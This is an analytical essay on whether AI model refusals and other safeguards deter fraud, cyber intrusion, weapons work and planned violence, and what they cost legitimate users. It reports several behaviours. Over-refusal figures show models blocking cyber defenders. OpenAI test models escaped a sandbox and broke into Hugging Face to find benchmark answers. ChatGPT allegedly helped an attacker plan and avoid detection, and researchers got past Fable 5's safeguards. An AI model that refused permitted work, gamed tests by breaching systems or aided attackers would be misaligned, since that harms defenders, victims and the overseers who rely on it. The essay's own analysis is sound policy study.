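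In the task where models had given poor advice, the original analysis found that 56 of the 77 people with models got through the planning step, but only 12 went on to succeed. This suggested that the practical work was the main obstacle. A later look at the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had worked from a faulty plan. Only 29 people had a plan that could have succeeded, so up to 41% of them completed the practical work.

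The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But bad information was a large part of the obstacle, and a better model can fix that. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants, so a refusal at this planning step would withhold more from a novice today than it would have in 2025.

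*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices' inexperience to prevent misuse, because some misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the participants who had only the web managed the routine procedure, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But few participants completed all three core tasks, so inexperience still seems to be a considerable barrier to the whole workflow.

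Automation could lower that barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, supplied it and dealt with some equipment failures, and the project didn't test whether novices could misuse it. If such laboratories become common, their operators will be able to refuse requests for physical work as well as for advice.

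### Guarding the whole workflow

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) introduced the company's strictest safeguards at the time, starting with Claude Opus 4. The safeguards include provider filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says they are meant to prevent help with "extended, end-to-end" work that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models". They are not meant to block single, commonly available facts.

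This aim doesn't match any single stage of a crime script. Safeguards need to cover a step if the model does it much better than the alternatives and its help could form part of a longer chain. They may leave out steps that a search engine can supply, even those that come just before the harm. So an offender who gets an answer to one simple question hasn't necessarily defeated the safeguards.

The laboratory trial gives some support to refusing help at every step, because the models' advantage was spread over nearly every step. Refusing help with any one of them would have removed only a little of that advantage. But the reanalysis shows that a single planning decision can ruin months of work, so a filter that reacted only to long conversations might let through the one answer that mattered. Anthropic's wording allows a model to refuse to give such an answer, because the exception covers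 only commonly available information.

Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. The trial's participants had quite similar backgrounds, since four fifths were undergraduates and most studied science or engineering. They had access to Opus 4 without its filters. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the safeguards when it introduced them, and the trial doesn't show that they were needed.

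In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors argues that developers should still build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Good filters can take months to develop, and four leading models came out while the trial was under way. The author also thinks the trial may have understated what models can do in practice, because many participants were slow to learn how to use them well.

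All of this concerns novices. Experts need less basic instruction, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that models will mostly give them speed, breadth and help with problems. If so, a refusal would slow a competent biologist but might stop a beginner.

### Chatbots and would-be attackers

Planned violence requires fewer specialised skills than laboratory work, so many attackers may not need a model's advice. But Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has, and that AI could give attackers some of the capability they lack.

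In a study published in 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested whether chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The chatbots helped about three quarters of the time on average and discouraged violence in only 12% of cases, according to Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*.

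The chatbots differed widely from these averages. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time. The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, mostly refused, and Claude also tried to discourage the user in 76% of its responses.

These results suggest that most of the chatbots did not act on signs of intent that built up over a conversation. The researchers put clues about motive into their messages, and Android Authority describes users who seemed distressed and gradually moved towards violence. A chatbot that kept helping may have missed these signs, or recognised them and answered anyway. Claude tried to discourage users, which is better evidence that it recognised their intent than a refusal alone would be, because a model can refuse a request just because of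 its subject.

Gizmodo considered the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. Its eighteen scenarios can't represent every kind of attacker, but the results for individual chatbots differ too much for this limitation to explain the differences. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* praises the study's use of experts and human reviewers. The paper's team is developing a benchmark that will assess whole conversations with simulated users at risk of turning to violence, which should better show when a chatbot detects the danger.

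The 75% measures willingness to help, not uplift, since some of the help may have been no better than a web search. A chatbot that discourages an attack might do more good by making the person less willing to go ahead. Under the block-or-inconvenience test, this lowers the most effort the offender will put in instead of making a step harder. The chatbot tests can't measure that effect because the users were only pretending.

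### After an account ban

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack because of conversations about gun violence. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, writes that OpenAI later admitted the attacker had returned to ChatGPT with another account and kept discussing plans for months.

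The ban at most inconvenienced the attacker. According to a lawsuit filed by survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government, ChatGPT also gave the attacker practical advice, encouraged the idea that the killings would bring fame, and helped with avoiding detection after the ban. These are allegations, though the complaint quotes chat logs. If they are accurate, the second account restored the attacker's access to the model, and the model failed to refuse when told why the first account had been closed.

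Nobody can tell whether consistent refusals would have prevented the attack. American prosecutors say the attacker also had help from a woman, who talked to the attacker for months and gave advice. They have charged her with conspiracy. A person willing to do that can provide the information and encouragement that a model refuses to give.

A survivor of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Neither case shows a refusal changing what an attacker did. As with fraud and intrusion, anyone who gave up after a refusal would probably have left no public record.

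Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI could have alerted the police. The complaint alleges that the company's investigators urged it to do so when it closed the first account, and that its leaders refused. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. The company's head, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting them. A warning might not have prevented the attack either, but the police could have visited the attacker and asked about access to weapons, which an AI company cannot do by refusing requests or banning accounts.

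## Where should refusals be aimed, and what do they cost legitimate users?

A provider that refused every request that could be part of a crime would also turn away people who prevent and investigate crimes, so it has to choose its targets. The block-or-inconvenience test implies four conditions for a useful one:

- Offenders use the model for that step.
- The substitutes are poor.
- The provider can tell harmful requests from ordinary ones.
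- The refusal comes before the model has done the useful work.

A rough formula combines them. Suppose a share q of offenders ask a model for help with a step, the provider refuses a share r of those offenders, and a share u of the work is still undone when the refusal comes. If m is the cost of the step with the model and s its cost with the best substitute, refusals add an average of

q × r × u × (s − m)

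to each offender's costs. The terms multiply, so a step that completely fails one condition is a useless target however well it meets the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of fraudsters ask a model to write a message and the provider immediately refuses 90% of them. If writing the message by hand takes half an hour longer, the average fraudster loses about 22 minutes. Suppose also that 30% of intruders ask a model to find a software flaw, and the provider refuses half of them when the work is half done. If finding the flaw without the model takes 200 hours longer, a refusal at the halfway point adds 100 hours, and the average intruder loses 15 hours.

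### Few steps meet all four conditions

The table applies three of the conditions to steps from earlier sections.

| Step | Do offenders use models for it? | Best substitute | Can a provider recognise a harmful request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching thousands of small targets | Yes | An open-weight model | Rarely |
| Chatting with scam victims | Yes | An open-weight model or paid staff | Rarely |
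| Writing an exploit for a known flaw | Yes | An open-weight model or a public exploit | It can recognise an exploit, but not who has permission |
| Finding flaws that only the newest closed models can find | Little evidence so far | Very few, for some months | It can recognise security work, but not its purpose |

Reconnaissance for email fraud looks like the work of a salesperson or fundraiser. Exploits are much easier to recognise, but an offender can usually get exploits for known flaws elsewhere.

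An episode in June 2026 shows how guarding a step that has many substitutes can burden legitimate users. Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the researchers' findings, but it named the models, so others could check its claims. It then trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. Legitimate users therefore lost some convenience, even though offenders could get the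 same help from older models.

An early refusal also has to rely on less evidence, because signs of an offender's purpose build up as the work proceeds. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested AI agents that operate a phone for the user. One model refused 37.9% of harmful tasks at the first step but 76% at some point during the task, so about half of its refusals came after it had started. An offender gains little if the agent has only opened an app, but a late refusal cannot undo a message the agent has already sent. Saebo and colleagues found a similar problem in *CyberDualEval*, where some refused runs had already produced a working exploit.

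The best target for refusals in the table is probably the use of the newest closed models to find unknown flaws, because there are so few substitutes. Those refusals also hurt defenders the most, for the same reason.

### One request in eight

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused people who were certainly defenders. They were student teams in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, who protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The models refused in 291 of the 2,390 single-request conversations analysed (12.2%), and the rate depended heavily on the task.

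| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But these rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained such words, so roughly seven in eight refusals must have had another trigger. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from the overall meaning of a request (a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but much less well from only whether it contained the suspicious words or a claim of authorisation (0.57). The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to attacks, which defensive work can hardly avoid.

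Students who said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). They may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, but a further test on the same tasks suggests that the claim itself partly caused the difference. Some suspicion is reasonable because an attacker can make the same claim, but it means that honest users can't avoid refusals by explaining themselves.

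The 12.2% includes generic advice as well as outright denials. Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and the open-weight Llama 3.3 (6.6%). Newer safeguards are often stricter, as the refusals of harmless requests in *CyberDualEval* showed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

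### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, defenders ran into these refusals during a real intrusion. OpenAI was testing some of its models on a hacking benchmark, and between 9 and 13 July the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left out the filters it uses for customers (OpenAI, 2026).

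Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyze a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. This required giving a model large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

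The refusals therefore only inconvenienced these defenders, who had an excellent substitute. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it had the staff and equipment to run one, but a hospital might have had neither. Hugging Face hasn't said how much time it lost to the refusals.

Hugging Face complains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that no usage policy bound the attacker, while providers' safeguards blocked the defenders. That contrast is real, but the attacker turned out to be a developer's test system with its safeguards reduced, so the case doesn't show how easily criminals avoid refusals. The company wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own equipment before an incident, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data in-house.

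### Narrow filters and broad ones

A narrow filter blocks a few severe steps, such as building an exploit or planning a biological attack, and allows the rest. It mainly affects preparation and the start of execution. It inconveniences few legitimate users while withholding the help that offenders would find hardest to replace. The best evidence comes from the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, in which stronger safeguards removed the model's material advantage over web search for one class of weapon.

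A provider can't always keep a filter narrow, as Claude Opus 5.5's refusals to explain flaws showed. A narrow filter can also miss dangerous work that looks like ordinary research. Anthropic used to block only a small set of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might want their help.

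Anthropic therefore chose broad filters for Fable 5, designed to catch even requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. In the company's tests of computer attacks, including reconnaissance and movement through a network, the filters kept the model from making any progress. The tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they show how much of an attack the filters cover, but not how well the filters withstand a determined attacker.

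Broad refusals also affect reconnaissance and early preparation, where they might discourage beginners before they have invested much. The Grok episode suggests that small obstacles deter casual users of image tools. There is hardly any such evidence for fraud and intrusion, and the beginners on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied were already getting little help from models.

The broad approach's burden on legitimate users was clearest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update two months later cut affected requests by about 85% in testing. By the company's own later standard, most of the original interventions had been unnecessary. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so professional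 biologists still couldn't use the model for much of their work.

Anthropic defends its filter by arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months. This is a good argument for a broad filter at launch, when the fewest alternatives can match the model's newest abilities. The argument gets weaker with time, and once open-weight models can do a step of a harmful task, there is little reason to keep refusing to help defenders with that step.

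### Partial answers

A model can give only the part of an answer that seems safe, rather than helping fully or not at all. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests than the earlier model o3 and considerably more helpful, and that its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

Partial answers should hinder offenders most when they need a finished product, such as a working exploit during preparation or a message to a victim during execution. They hinder reconnaissance much less, since general information may be all the offender wants at that stage. Even at later stages, a general answer can be harmful. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compares requests for the same task with benign, ambiguous and malicious purposes, and reports that models sometimes give unsafe answers even in abstract terms. It also reports that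 models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task. The laboratory trial showed that even a single piece of planning advice can matter a great deal.

Both papers grade the answers. Neither measures whether an offender who receives a partial answer takes longer or gives up.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filters passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic argues that users flagged by mistake are far better off with an answer from Opus 4.8 than with a refusal.

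An offender also gets the weaker model's help, but that help may add little risk. In *CyberDualEval*, Opus 4.8 produced working results for risky requests much less often than the open-weight models did. If Opus 4.8 behaves similarly on requests passed from Fable 5, the offender gets less help than an open-weight model would provide, and refusing outright would add little protection.

This reasoning works for difficult parts of preparation, such as finding an unknown flaw, but not for most of the work in a scam, which a weaker model can do well enough. A provider must also keep checking that the weaker model is less useful to offenders than open-weight alternatives, especially when it replaces that model with a newer one. By August, biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

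Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable's answers about developing advanced AI models without telling users. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, describes a "huge outcry", after which the company apologised and made these interventions visible. Hiding them might waste an offender's time, because the offender wouldn't know to try elsewhere. But an honest user who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor may rely on it, which could be dangerous in security or medicine.

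### Access for verified defenders

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking the user's identity or qualifications before a model answers sensitive dual-use requests. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users are no worse off, and those who pass the check can get answers they would have been refused.

Extending the checks to requests that models now answer would inconvenience some people, though perhaps not many. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. An ordinary identity check costs less than $2 per user. But the proposal is only a design, and the evidence for it is weaker than its title suggests.

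OpenAI and Anthropic now run such schemes for computer security. They allow the parts of preparation and execution that strict filters block, such as testing whether an exploit works. In OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, the lower tier gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the usual filters, and the higher tier gives them models trained for security work. Removing the filters made little difference on OpenAI's internal set of advanced requests, but the higher tier's model completed nearly all of them, while its predecessor completed 57.3%.

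So verification can restore access for defenders, provided that the company also changes the model. Neither company has published figures on whether verification keeps offenders out. An approved account would be valuable to a thief, and some of the attackers in Anthropic's September report were already using stolen access keys. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company trained its newest security model to be more cautious about what users intend, so even in a specialist model it isn't relying on verification alone.

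Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its programme within seven business days, which is longer than the whole intrusion at Hugging Face lasted. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its own programme only after the break-in. Defenders therefore have to apply before they need access, and small organisations that have never suffered an attack may not think to do so.

Some defenders can't get full access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, and the program's rules limit individuals to the lowest, including independent researchers and people who maintain free software in their spare time, even if millions of computers depend on that software. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation for the highest tier. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence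 or police customers.

Wybitul acknowledges that certificates available only in some countries would exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere, and that linking names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Under Anthropic's programme, the company must normally retain users' data to look for misuse. An open-weight model running on a defender's own machine avoids both problems, so it may appeal even to people who qualify for verified access.

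### Judging the conversation or the account

Examining a user's requests together should help most with reconnaissance and the social parts of execution, where each message looks innocent but the pattern may not. *Magnet* (2026) finds that checks on single sessions can miss misuse spread over several sessions, and recommends tracking what a user obtains over time.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) measures how well automatic monitors can do this within long sessions of computer work. One monitor, ICP, reads signals from inside the model as it runs. The study compares ICP with Kimi K3, an ordinary model that reads and judges the session.

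| Monitor and setting | Harmful sessions caught | Ordinary coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ICP, strict about false alarms | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| ICP, more lenient | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| Kimi K3, strict about false alarms | 57.6% | 0.13% |
| Kimi K3, more lenient | 75.5% | 2.93% |

Harmful sessions are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 100 of every 100,000 sessions were harmful, then at the strict setting, ICP would catch 68 of them and also flag about 2,000 ordinary ones. Kimi K3 would catch 58 and flag about 130 ordinary ones, although its false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on so few flags. Most users flagged by either monitor would be innocent, so a provider could reasonably use the flags to decide which sessions its staff should read, but not to ban people automatically.

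To judge accounts, a provider has to keep records. Anthropic retains all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The company says that it won't train on this data and that it logs every time an employee views it, but customers with confidential data may still object.

Action against accounts usually comes late, but it can uncover whole operations, as OpenAI's investigation of the Takaichi campaign did. Bans have been less effective, since scam centres often start again and the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another account.

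### Measures outside the model

Email services, banks, social networks and software makers can disrupt a crime even if the offender used an uncensored model or no model. They act mostly on execution and concealment, which in fraud include much of the work that is hardest for models to recognise as harmful.

The evidence on message delivery is mainly Cisco Talos's judgement. The evidence on payments is stronger, because the trade in counterfeit software collapsed after its sellers lost their banks. Social networks' removal of accounts in the Takaichi campaign is weaker evidence, because few people were reading those accounts.

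These measures also burden legitimate users. A limit on bursts of email can hold up a charity's appeal, and a mandatory delay before payment makes every honest supplier wait. An AI company can't impose either measure, but it can share what it learns, such as the addresses or hashtags an operation uses, with companies that can act on it.

Hugging Face staff stopped the intruder by closing the flaws it had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. AI helped them find out what had happened, but they didn't need to know which model was behind the attack to make the repairs, and they still didn't know when Hugging Face first published its account.
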